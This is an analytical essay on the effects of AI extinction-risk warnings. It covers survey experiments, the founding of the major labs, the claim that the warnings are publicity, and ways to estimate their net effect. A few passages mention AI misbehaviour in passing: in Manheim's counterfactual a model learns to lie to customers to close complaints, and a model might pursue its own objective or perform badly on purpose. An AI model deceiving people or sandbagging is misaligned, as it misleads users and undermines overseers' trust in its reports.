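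Loss has serious weaknesses as a basis for a limit. It doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which they learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a lab could stay above the agreed loss and still build a much more capable model. Loss figures from different labs would be hard to compare, and nobody knows how low loss can go or exactly which dangers appear at a given level. A lab could also game the measure. For example, Larsen and colleagues suggest that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z and therefore predicts ordinary text badly. They still think a limit on loss would be good as one part of a larger scheme. OpenAI's proposal leaves open where the first limit should be and what a lab would have to show before crossing it.

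## What do experiments show about how readers respond to AI risk warnings?

The AI companies' delays in 2026 had too many causes to show what a warning does by itself. A survey experiment can isolate a warning's effect by randomly assigning people to read either the warning or something else. With enough people, the groups start out much alike, so a difference in their answers afterwards probably comes from the text. But these experiments mostly measure what ordinary people think a few minutes after reading, not how all warnings together affect the risk itself.

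### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings often argue that the warnings draw attention away from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, call this the distraction hypothesis. They tested it on 10,800 people in three online experiments in 2024. One group read the headlines and a few opening lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across groups.

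Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how many points the extinction headlines moved the ratings compared with the control group.

| Rating | February (3,000 Americans) | May (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | June (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
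| AI can cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so some were bound to look true by chance. After they corrected for this, only the two effects on existential harm and the rise of 0.18 were clearly different from zero. So the headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

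The fall of 0.42 in May is the only result that favours the distraction hypothesis. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and it did not reappear in the larger June experiment. But all the June participants were American, while half the May participants were British, so the June result can't rule out that the headlines distracted British readers.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to public agendas, funding and regulators' attention. A regulator with limited staff has to choose what they work on, even if individual people can worry about two things at once. The British institute's shift from bias to security in 2025 is roughly what the critics feared, though the government had other reasons for it.

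### Catastrophe or everyday harm

Some campaigners now think that talk of extinction is a poor way to rouse the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children were the most consistent, and those about existential risk came last. Even people aged 18 to 24, who liked the existential risk messages better than most people did, ranked them fourth of the six themes.

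A theme can come last in the ranking even if its messages work. Everyone in this test read a message, so it can't show whether an extinction message makes people more willing to sign a petition than they would have been anyway. With only three messages per theme, one badly written message can also greatly affect a theme's score. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work in campaigning and advocacy, hope that anger about jobs and children will create demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. But parents worried about chatbots could win strict age checks, which would do nothing to stop a model from escaping its developer's control.

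Longer texts can change some opinions within an hour. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views, and found little effect. To check that reading could change views at all, they also gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks. One excerpt suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

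These readers came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if the packet had changed their opinion than if it hadn't. This ratio measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change. The readers also lost confidence in safety testing, though the evidence for this was weaker, with a ratio of about 37. That is awkward for governments, which have responded to the warnings mainly by testing models. A voter who learns that AI is very dangerous may conclude that tests are useless, and then either demand a ban or give up.

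The evidence about testing is weaker than the ratio suggests. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so some of the change could come from the questions. The questions on losing control of AI have the same problem, and their results were inconclusive. Hou and colleagues also compared readers of the packet only with their own earlier answers.

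Hou and colleagues took their final measurements in the same session as the reading, and Hoes and Gilardi describe no later follow-up. A quarter-point shift might fade by the next day, or grow if readers see similar headlines every week.

### Legislators

In late 2021, two political scientists and an AI think tank emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Some emails told a story about AI, others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and a control version only described the think tank. The emails also differed in whether they emphasised technological competition or ethics. The researchers measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control version, and stories raised it by 34 percent.

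None of the emails warned of a catastrophe. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes one story about rivalry with China and another about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of faulty facial recognition. The experiment still bears on Cowen's claim that governments will treat AI as a contest with foreign rivals. If legislators were especially inclined to see AI that way, they should have clicked more on the emails about competition, but they clicked on both kinds equally often, regardless of party. This is only mild evidence against Cowen, because he was writing about security officials in Washington, who have to deal with China's army, while state legislators don't.

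A legislator who clicks on a warning is showing interest but may not change position. *Limits of Lobbying* describes four experiments, none of them about AI, in which three lobbyists gave policy information to members of two state legislatures. The information had no detectable effect on the members' positions when it came from a lobbyist, but it did when it came from a legislative staffer. If the same is true of AI, a letter from a government's own safety institute should be more persuasive than one with the same content from a campaign group or a company.

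There seem to be no experiments on national ministers and security officials, who could regulate or fund a frontier lab. Even ordinary surveys of politicians are uncommon, as *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes.

### The risk of polarisation

American opinion on AI had not split along party lines by October 2025, when the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults and concluded that AI is "not a polarized issue". Political ideology predicts people's views of AI science much less well than their views of climate science, according to *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025).

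Responses to AI risk warnings could become more partisan. In the Wisconsin survey, Republicans and Democrats differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, and the best-known warnings rely heavily on the names of scientists such as Hinton and Bengio. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2025) observe in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan, and they examine how partisan conflict can develop on such an issue. Since then, Bernie Sanders, on the left, has called for a ban on superintelligence, and a Republican president's adviser has expressed contempt for "Doomer narratives". Such statements could divide voters, because people who know little about a subject often take their cue from politicians they already like.

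A partisan warning might still produce laws, but they would last only until the other party won, as happened to Biden's executive order. The wording of a warning may matter too. In the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest people, while messages about existential risk did badly with nearly everyone. The obvious next experiment would attribute the same extinction warning to a Republican, a Democrat or a scientist. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples for ideology, but they varied the subject of the headlines, not who gave the warning.

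### AI researchers

People who work on AI are harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, mostly academics, and randomly assigned each to read one of four short texts. Three were warnings: an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", and a passage from Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness". The fourth was a WIRED article on preventing misuse of AI, which didn't mention AGI or extinction. Participants rated nine statements before and after reading, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about".

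Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Field suggests that a single text is unlikely to change experts' settled worldviews. Some see AI as a controllable tool, and others see it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Field may be right, but the experiment was too small to show it. Only 87 people, about 22 per text, reached the questions after the reading, so Field could easily have missed an effect the size of the one Hoes and Gilardi found. About one in ten of the people Field emailed took part, and they may have had stronger opinions than the rest.

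Many of the experts knew little about the arguments they were judging. About 63 percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation and resources. Experts who knew the term were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field infers that ignorance of the arguments may explain some of the scepticism, though people who already fear AI are more likely to read about it.

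When asked what was wrong with the text they had read, one participant complained that the United States was copying Europe's "incredibly stupid behavior" by restricting AI while "enemy nations" were overtaking it. This response favors racing other countries on AI, but it's a single comment, and the person may have held that view for years. Field also asked when humanity should build AGI, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible". The paper reports the answers by profession and belief, not by which text people read, so it doesn't show whether any of the warnings made experts want to build AGI faster.

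### Does danger make people want to race?

A warning can cause racing only if it makes readers see AI as more powerful, want a particular company or country to get it first, and put money or work into making that happen. Researchers have some evidence on the first two steps, but no published experiment seems to have measured whether people want to invest in AI or work on it after reading that it is dangerous. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because a warning could increase the risk if readers respond this way.

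The extinction headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments made people think AI more capable of causing catastrophe, but this doesn't show that they thought it more useful to its owner. In their May experiment, Hoes and Gilardi also asked how powerful people thought AI was, though they don't discuss the answers in the article. Hou and colleagues came closer to measuring usefulness by asking whether AI will match or surpass doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, whether people would prefer it to a human, and whether it will replace human experts and human contact. The combined score for these answers hardly changed after the Doomsday packet, and the data were seven times more likely if there had been no change than if there had been one. However, the combined score could hide an effect if changes in individual answers cancelled out. For example, a frightened reader might become more convinced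 that AI doctors will be better than human ones, but also less willing to use them.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, found that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of military AI, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that some people may worry about AI because they consider it powerful. One would expect this result if danger makes people want to race, but the survey shows only a correlation. People who think the world is full of threats might both fear AI and want a stronger army.

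The best experiment on beating a rival suggests the opposite. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults. According to GovAI's chapter on the experiment, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, everyone first read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. The first urged America to invest heavily and stay ahead. The second said that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

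The Musk article reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27 percent. The other two articles, including the one that called for racing, had little effect. Musk's and Hawking's warnings both mentioned a catastrophic war, but only Musk's had much effect, so the result may depend on the wording, the speaker or luck. Musk's article also described the race itself as the danger, while most warnings about superintelligence describe the technology as dangerous and leave readers to work out what to do about China. Many Americans already have an answer, since 43 percent said in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) that it was extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI.

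A laboratory game suggests that people who are already racing focus more on their rival than on the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of players chose in each round between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice raised a player's risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

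Players took unsafe steps about as often when the maximum was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. They took more risks after a rival had done so. When a player was level with the rival and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an unsafe reply by roughly 80 percent. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks, as weak teams do in the Armstrong model when each team knows only its own capability. These findings about rivals are exploratory, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after their original predictions had failed. An AI catastrophe would also hurt everyone, while the setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The players knew the true odds, which readers of a warning do not.

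Critics have long claimed that extinction talk brings in money by making AI sound impressive. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation for the timing: ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the investment then increased the fear. Researchers could help settle this with an experiment in which engineers or investors read a text saying that AI will be powerful, a text saying that it will be powerful and hard to control, or neither. Each person would then divide real money between shares in an AI company and a charity for safety research.

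### Why founders and funders are different

Even a perfect survey of the public would reveal little about the few dozen people who start or finance frontier labs. Suppose an extinction warning leads one reader in 100,000 (an invented figure) to found or fund a lab. If a quarter of Hoes and Gilardi's participants read the extinction headlines, there was less than a 3 percent chance that even one such person was among them. A story with ten million readers would produce about a hundred. The other readers might become a little more cautious, and the average response would then make the warning look effective.

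Founders also engaged with the subject more than the participants in these experiments, who saw only a few headlines or pages chosen by someone else. Legg spent years thinking about superintelligence before he helped start DeepMind, and Altman had read all of Bostrom's book. Altman could also respond by writing to Musk to propose a laboratory, while the participants could only select an answer.

These experiments also didn't measure the beliefs behind a founder's decision to start an AI company: that somebody will build the technology anyway, and that he would be more careful. A warning might strengthen either belief, or weaken the first by persuading him that governments are about to step in. Field's experts are the closest to founders, but only about 16 percent of them worked in industry, and engineers don't usually decide whether to start a company.

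## Would the AI companies have been built without the warnings?

Nobody can know which AI companies would have appeared over the last 25 years without the warnings. Guesses from people who knew the founders or shared their fears range from a delay of a few months to no race at all. Some of these people are answering different questions. DeepMind, for example, might never have opened without help from people who feared AI, but somebody else might have opened a similar lab a year or two later, and that lab could have moved faster or slower than DeepMind did.

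### The people who blame the warnings

Some of the harshest criticism comes from people who helped spread the concern. Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI risk. In March 2023 he and Ben Pace closed an office they had opened in Berkeley, California, for people working on such risks, and published the messages in which they had explained why. Habryka wrote that ideas about AI safety, and the communities around them, had played a "pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought this had probably brought AGI a good deal closer. He would have felt better about a world with none of the three companies, though he was very unsure.

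Habryka had spent almost a decade building up that community, so he had reason to hope he was wrong. His evidence was mostly his own observation that people worried about AGI were responsible for a large share of the progress towards it, and that learning about the danger seemed to make people want to race rather than hesitate. He also blamed safety research. He guessed that training models on people's judgements of their answers, which Amodei's team had worked on at OpenAI, had removed an obstacle to selling the models and so brought a great deal of money into AI.

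Habryka considered another explanation for the first observation but thought it less likely. In 2010 it took an unusual openness to strange ideas to believe in AGI at all. People with that openness were more likely than other engineers both to worry about AGI and to try building it, even if the worry played no part in their decision to build. Legg fits this explanation fairly well, since a hopeful book had already convinced him that human-level AI was coming when he wrote about its dangers.

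When another LessWrong user asked whether he meant a speed-up of more than a decade, Habryka put the chance of that at about 3 percent. He reasoned that someone would have tried the same things within ten years anyway, because computing was getting so cheap. Another participant, who was angry about what had happened, guessed an average speed-up of around five years.

Landau-Taylor (2025) expresses less doubt in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. He argues that the "doomers" inspired the labs they now oppose by spreading the belief that superintelligence is achievable and supremely powerful. Thiel and Tallinn, two early investors in DeepMind, were donors to Yudkowsky's institute or its wider movement. Musk and Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and co-founded OpenAI months later. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation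 that funds work on AI risk, directed $30 million to OpenAI, and Karnofsky, who helped run the foundation, joined OpenAI's board. Anthropic got $500 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose chief executive was a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers. From 2015 the movement also invited the heads of AI labs to speak and recruit at its conferences.

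Some of this doesn't bear on whether the companies would exist. OpenAI was more than a year old when it received the $30 million, and Anthropic was already operating when FTX invested, so the money could have helped them grow but not helped found them. The conference came early enough to matter, but in his emails to Musk that spring, Altman gave Google as the reason to hurry and didn't mention the conference. Recruitment may have affected the pace of research more than the founding of any company. A commenter on *What Just Happened?*, a retrospective on AI alignment, says that MIRI's attempt to solve the technical problem did no great harm but that Open Philanthropy's funding of OpenAI did.

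Landau-Taylor also reports that people foresaw the problem. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the community, one of them then the head of MIRI, why they expected publicity about AGI to help when it might inspire people to speed up the research. By his account, given 12 years later, both knew the argument and considered that outcome entirely plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would be larger. He admits that those who worried in 2013 wrongly expected a contest like the Space Race, rather than competition for profit between American companies. This somewhat weakens his case, since companies don't usually need a warning to pursue profit.

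The boldest claim comes from the philosopher Émile Torres, who considers it plausible, in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, that without the doomers there would probably be no AGI race today. The best evidence concerns DeepMind. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, where MIRI introduced them to Thiel. Hassabis then went to Thiel's house and asked for money, and Thiel invested $1.85 million. But Torres writes that without the summit DeepMind might not have got going, "or at least not when it did". That qualification allows that the race would only have started later, which is a much weaker claim than that there would be no race.

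### Removing the warnings or removing Yudkowsky

Many of these arguments are about a world without Yudkowsky, which would differ from a world without his warnings because he began as an enthusiast for superintelligence. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Wei Dai, 2025) cites an article saying that Legg first came across the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, though Legg himself credits Kurzweil's book. Even if the talk did influence Legg, it was not a risk warning, because Yudkowsky did not yet think superintelligence was dangerous. In 2001 Yudkowsky set up a mailing list whose advertised topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the moment when AI begins to redesign itself. Salon reports that Legg contributed to that list.

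The summit's founders also included people who were hopeful about AI. Yudkowsky founded it in 2006 with Kurzweil and Thiel, so Thiel was already interested in the subject before he invested in DeepMind. One can easily imagine Kurzweil and Thiel holding a similar conference with no speakers on extinction, and Hassabis asking for money there.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares express "ambivalence or regret" about side effects of MIRI's work, such as the introduction to DeepMind's funder, but they don't say that the warnings themselves were a mistake. They write that anybody who wanted to build genuinely smart AI had to dismiss MIRI's warnings first. They add in a footnote that if Altman is right about Yudkowsky's role in starting OpenAI, this happened despite Yudkowsky's objection that it was "a terrible, terrible idea". People who issued a warning might naturally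 remember it as an obstacle, but Yudkowsky and Soares's account fits the emails in which OpenAI's founders worried more about who would own AI than about whether anyone could control it.

Wei Dai, who had argued with Yudkowsky about strategy since 2004, instead blames MIRI's long-held plan to build a friendly superintelligence itself. In a video posted in 2011, Yudkowsky summed up the reasoning as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." Wei Dai argues that this plan predictably inspired DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race and made it very hard for people calling for a halt to get attention.

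Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, doubts that Hassabis founded DeepMind to beat MIRI to superintelligence, because Hassabis probably expected MIRI to build nothing powerful, and DeepMind took a very different technical approach. Legg wrote in a 2009 blog post that betting on a single project was almost certain to fail, which supports Byrnes. But Byrnes thinks there is a good case, at least at first glance, that MIRI's publicity about superintelligence brought AGI closer, while also helping to create the field that tries to make it safe. If he is right, the attention MIRI drew to superintelligence had more effect than the example it set. Wei Dai's complaint about the calls for a halt raises a further difficulty, because he compares MIRI's message with a different warning, that nobody should build superintelligence, rather than with no warning at all.

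### What would have happened anyway

One reader who replied to Habryka and Pace was sure that Anthropic would not exist without effective altruism, but questioned whether the same was true of OpenAI and DeepMind. On OpenAI, the reader pointed out that "there were EA events where key players talked" is a much weaker claim. On DeepMind, the reader could recall only a story that Yudkowsky had accidentally convinced one founder to work on AGI, and asked what other arguments there were.

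Other sceptics argue that popular culture and improving hardware would have drawn people to AI anyway. The idea of thinking machines was in introductory philosophy courses, robot takeovers were a staple of science fiction, and the chess computer Deep Blue had been a major cultural event. Engineers knew that chips kept getting better, and writers such as Kurzweil were predicting when computers would overtake people. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet recognised images much better than earlier systems, and anybody could see that such systems might become valuable. One commenter who made several of these points guessed that without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement, different companies would be leading by 2025, fewer people would work on alignment, and AI would be perhaps six months to a year behind. On this view, introducing founders to investors speeds things up slightly, because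 other people were pursuing the same opportunities.

DeepMind's sale is good evidence for the sceptics. Google and Facebook both wanted the lab by 2014, though neither Page nor Zuckerberg seems to have worried much about extinction. Both companies could have hired researchers and built their own labs. But four years is a long time in this field, and the sale is weaker evidence about 2010, when few investors would listen to anyone who talked about AGI.

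The large companies' behavior after GPT-3 offers evidence for both sides. By the time ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Google, DeepMind and Meta had all built language models at least as large as GPT-3, so they clearly had the means. But they mostly held back from releasing them as public products. Without OpenAI they might have waited even longer, in which case a delay of six months to a year looks too short. On the other hand, a start-up with no interest in superintelligence could also have discovered the large demand that ChatGPT revealed.

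| Company | What people worried about AI contributed | What might have replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | The introduction to Thiel, some early money, Legg's interest in safety | Another investor, or jobs for its founders at Google or Facebook |
| OpenAI | Part of Musk's and Altman's reasons for starting it, later a large grant | Fear of Google's power, or another start-up selling language models |
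| Anthropic | Most of its founders' reasons, its first investors, many early staff | The same people staying at OpenAI |

Altman and Musk founded OpenAI largely in response to DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. If DeepMind had failed to raise money in 2010, the other two companies might not exist in anything like their present form, so a small early influence could have had large effects. But because the companies' origins are linked, historians can't count them as three separate pieces of evidence that warnings lead people to found AI labs.

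Anthropic is the clearest case of a company that exists because of the warnings. It is also the case where their effect on the speed of AI development is hardest to work out. If its founders had stayed at OpenAI, OpenAI might have moved faster because it kept some of the people who knew most about training large models, or slower because it had one less competitor.

### A quieter history of AI

In 2025 David Manheim, who works on AI policy, challenged the assumption that without the warnings AI would have arrived later and the world would have had more time to make it safe. Many people who regret the warnings tend to assume this, as do their critics. Manheim wrote a short alternative history in which Yudkowsky never talked to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, leading scientists such as Hinton never became worried, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never existed.

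In this history AlexNet still appears, and researchers invent the transformer, the design behind modern language models, because they need better machine translation. But nobody talks about general intelligence or spends much on making models larger. In 2021 cloud companies begin selling crude language models as "Language Parroting Systems", which customers use for procurement and help desks. Nobody trains the models on human preferences, because that would be expensive. When one model learns to close customers' complaints by lying to them, the company apologises and installs a dashboard. The large technology firms don't discover until the mid-2020s that bigger models work much better. They then quietly invest billions, using chips that have improved in the meantime. By 2028 they have mostly caught up with the timetable in *AI 2027*, people are handing over more and more decisions to AI,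 and safety has only just begun to seem urgent.

A company that starts later can progress faster, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the cost of a given amount of computing halves every two years. A company that makes its first big investment four years late gets four times as much computing for its money, so it can skip the smaller models that other companies would have released and studied along the way. This makes the final delay shorter than four years, but it also gives people less experience with models that are flawed but not yet dangerous.

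The argument depends on chips improving on schedule even though fewer AI companies are buying them. In Manheim's scenario, gamers and cryptocurrency miners keep up the demand. The scenario also includes deals that let more firms make the machines needed for advanced chips, but those deals have little to do with whether anybody warned about AI. Without the deals, the late starters might catch up more slowly or not at all.

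Manheim's claim that companies would have neglected safety is easier to believe, though profit might have produced some of the same habits. A model that ignores instructions or insults customers is hard to sell. If training on human preferences was as good for business as Habryka thinks, someone would have had a strong reason to invent it even without the warnings. Manheim answers a similar objection by distinguishing between fixing individual errors and running a safety programme. He argues that engineers who regard their model as a clever parrot would fix each error as a bug, but would have no reason to check whether the model was pursuing an objective of its own or performing badly on purpose.

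Manheim also thinks the sceptics make technology sound inevitable. He asks whether Microsoft and Facebook, with the goals they had, would have concentrated on language models, and he gives solar power as an example of an available technology that people neglected for a couple of decades. He admits that his own history is only a story and that "none of this is evidence". He means it as a caution against the more familiar, equally fictitious story of a slower and safer world.

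### Is the danger talk advertising?

Many critics of the industry would say that this takes the founders too seriously. They regard talk of catastrophe as a way to make a product sound powerful. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that it belongs to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* contrasts the tobacco industry, which responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research, with AI executives, who direct attention to harms that haven't happened yet. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called the warnings "a form of bluffing", but he also told Popular Science, for *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, that most signatories of one warning meant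 well.

GPT-2 is the usual example. When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, it released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. Newspapers wrote about an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent graduates had built and released their own copy. The episode made OpenAI famous, although GPT-2's writing often became incoherent after a few paragraphs. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019.

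The sequence fits the advertising explanation, but it also fits a sincere precaution that turned out to be unnecessary. OpenAI had no commercial product to advertise until the following year, although it did need investors and staff. Its founders had agreed in private emails in January 2016 to become less open as their research became more dangerous, which suggests that they didn't invent the policy for publicity. OpenAI's stated concern was that people would misuse GPT-2, not that the model would escape control, so the episode is weak evidence of what OpenAI believed about extinction.

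A warning can be good publicity and still be accurate. In spring 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities, and critics compared the decision to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. The warning may well have impressed customers, but that April Mythos also became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended test network run by Britain's AI Security Institute.

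The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of Parliament that it is "demonstrably false" that warnings of AI risk are a corporate publicity stunt, according to the record on openparliament.ca. He said the concern goes back decades, to long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so the companies didn't invent it. They could still use it to sell things, and Krueger allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. He said people build AI despite the danger because they believe somebody else will do it otherwise, because they want to make a great deal of money and, for some, because they want AI to replace humanity.

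The argument returned in September 2026, when the safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote a post about the danger of extinction a few weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people took the post for a blunder or calculated fear marketing. But Hinton, who has no AI company to promote, has put the chance of extinction from AI at 10 to 20 percent.

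In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that if the labs believe their warnings, it is monstrous to keep building, and if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. This overlooks the founder who believes the warnings but keeps building because he expects someone more careless to take over if he stops. That founder may be wrong, but he is neither cynical nor indifferent to the danger.

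Knowing whether the founders believe their own warnings helps to establish why they started their companies, but it is very weak evidence about whether those companies would have been built without the warnings. A founder who is terrified of superintelligence may start a company that somebody else would have started for the money. And if a founder invents his fears to raise funds that he could not have raised without them, his warnings speed up AI even though they are insincere.

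If warnings of danger work as advertising, critics who call them hype and critics who call them a sincere mistake should both expect them to attract money and talented people to the labs. Bender and Landau-Taylor would agree on this, though they would disagree about nearly everything else. It is hard to say how much the warnings attracted, because investors could also try the models themselves, especially ChatGPT, without having read anything about extinction.

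## Can the net effect of risk warnings be estimated?

The dispute over who would have built AI without the warnings covers only part of what the warnings did. DeepMind's early start matters to the danger only if it changed the chance of a catastrophe, and some of the same warnings also led to safety institutes, laws and a field of research. The net effect takes in everything that people did in response:

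net effect = P(catastrophe with the warnings) − P(catastrophe without the warnings)

If the risk is 18 percent with the warnings and would have been 20 percent without them, the net effect of the warnings is a reduction of 2 percentage points.

To estimate the second probability, which is counterfactual, one has to imagine the world as it was just before the warnings, remove only the warnings, and let everything else continue. Comparing situations in which people warn with situations in which they don't would give a different answer, because people warn more when a technology looks dangerous. Similarly, patients whose doctors refer them to a cardiologist have more heart attacks than other people, though the referrals don't cause them.

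An estimate also depends on which warnings we suppose were never made. Without the pause letter, little might have changed, because the extinction statement followed two months later and somebody would probably have written something similar anyway. Removing every warning since 2000 would change far more. Adding up the effects of removing each warning separately therefore may not give the effect of removing them all.

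The net effect also depends on which catastrophes are counted. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying superintelligence gives researchers more time to make it safe, but also leaves people exposed for longer to other dangers that a safe superintelligence could reduce, such as those from synthetic biology. If the warnings sped up AI development, an estimate that counts every kind of catastrophe should therefore subtract something from the estimated harm of that speedup. The estimates below count only catastrophes caused by AI, since those are what the warnings forecast.

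People also want things other than a lower risk of catastrophe, such as longer lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence could raise this to about 1,400 by curing disease and ageing. Their life expectancy would then be higher if superintelligence were built immediately than if it were never built, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent. By that measure, warnings that bring AI sooner could benefit people now alive even if they make a catastrophe more likely.

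### Why nobody can measure it directly

Researchers test whether a drug prevents heart attacks by giving it to some patients and withholding it from others. Risk warnings can't be tested this way because there is no second world in which the extinction statement never appeared. Even if the world could be copied, detecting a drop in risk from 20 percent to 18 percent would take about 6,000 worlds with the warnings and 6,000 without, by the usual standards of a medical trial.

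Drug trials also assume that patients don't pass the drug to one another, but people who read warnings influence other people. Altman read about superintelligence and wrote to Musk, and together they founded a lab whose staff later founded Anthropic. Governments copy each other too. The United States announced its safety institute at a summit that Britain called. A researcher who treated Britain as the warned country and the United States as the comparison would see a new institute in each and conclude that the warning had no effect, although it might have led to both.

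Progress in AI can produce both warnings and racing. OpenAI released GPT-4 eight days before the pause letter, and the model frightened some people and excited others. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* cites figures showing that funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose almost eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion, and it finds no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. Warnings and investment would have risen together that year even if no investor had read a warning.

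The catastrophe hasn't happened, so researchers have to count things like tests, delays or repairs instead. When the American institute found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed them within a business day. Such repairs are easy to record, but nobody has the data to estimate how much they reduce the risk of extinction.

The estimate also depends on the year in which it is made. In *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, David Manheim's story of a world without the warnings, AI development starts years later but nearly catches up, partly because a model as large as GPT-4 costs a few million dollars to build instead of a hundred million or more. A historian comparing that world with the real one in 2021 would conclude that the warnings had sped up AI by years, while one making the comparison in 2028 would find that they had sped it up very little.

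### What the available methods can deliver

Researchers can still measure pieces of the effect. Each method needs an assumption that the others may not.

| Method | Partial effect it identifies | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Process tracing | Whether a warning contributed to one particular decision | The surviving documents show people's real reasons |
| Event study | The jump in something measurable, such as spending, just after one warning | Nothing else moved it in those days, and nobody saw the warning coming |
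| Comparison between countries | How much more a heavily warned country changed than a lightly warned one | The two would otherwise have changed alike, and neither influenced the other |
| Randomised messages | The average change in what readers think or click on | The change lasts, and the readers who matter most respond like the rest |
| Expert elicitation | Informed guesses about any quantity, including the net effect | Experts can judge a world nobody has seen, and don't all err in the same direction |
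| Simulation | How far an outcome, usually a date, moves when one input changes | The equations resemble real AI research |

#### Documents, dates and countries

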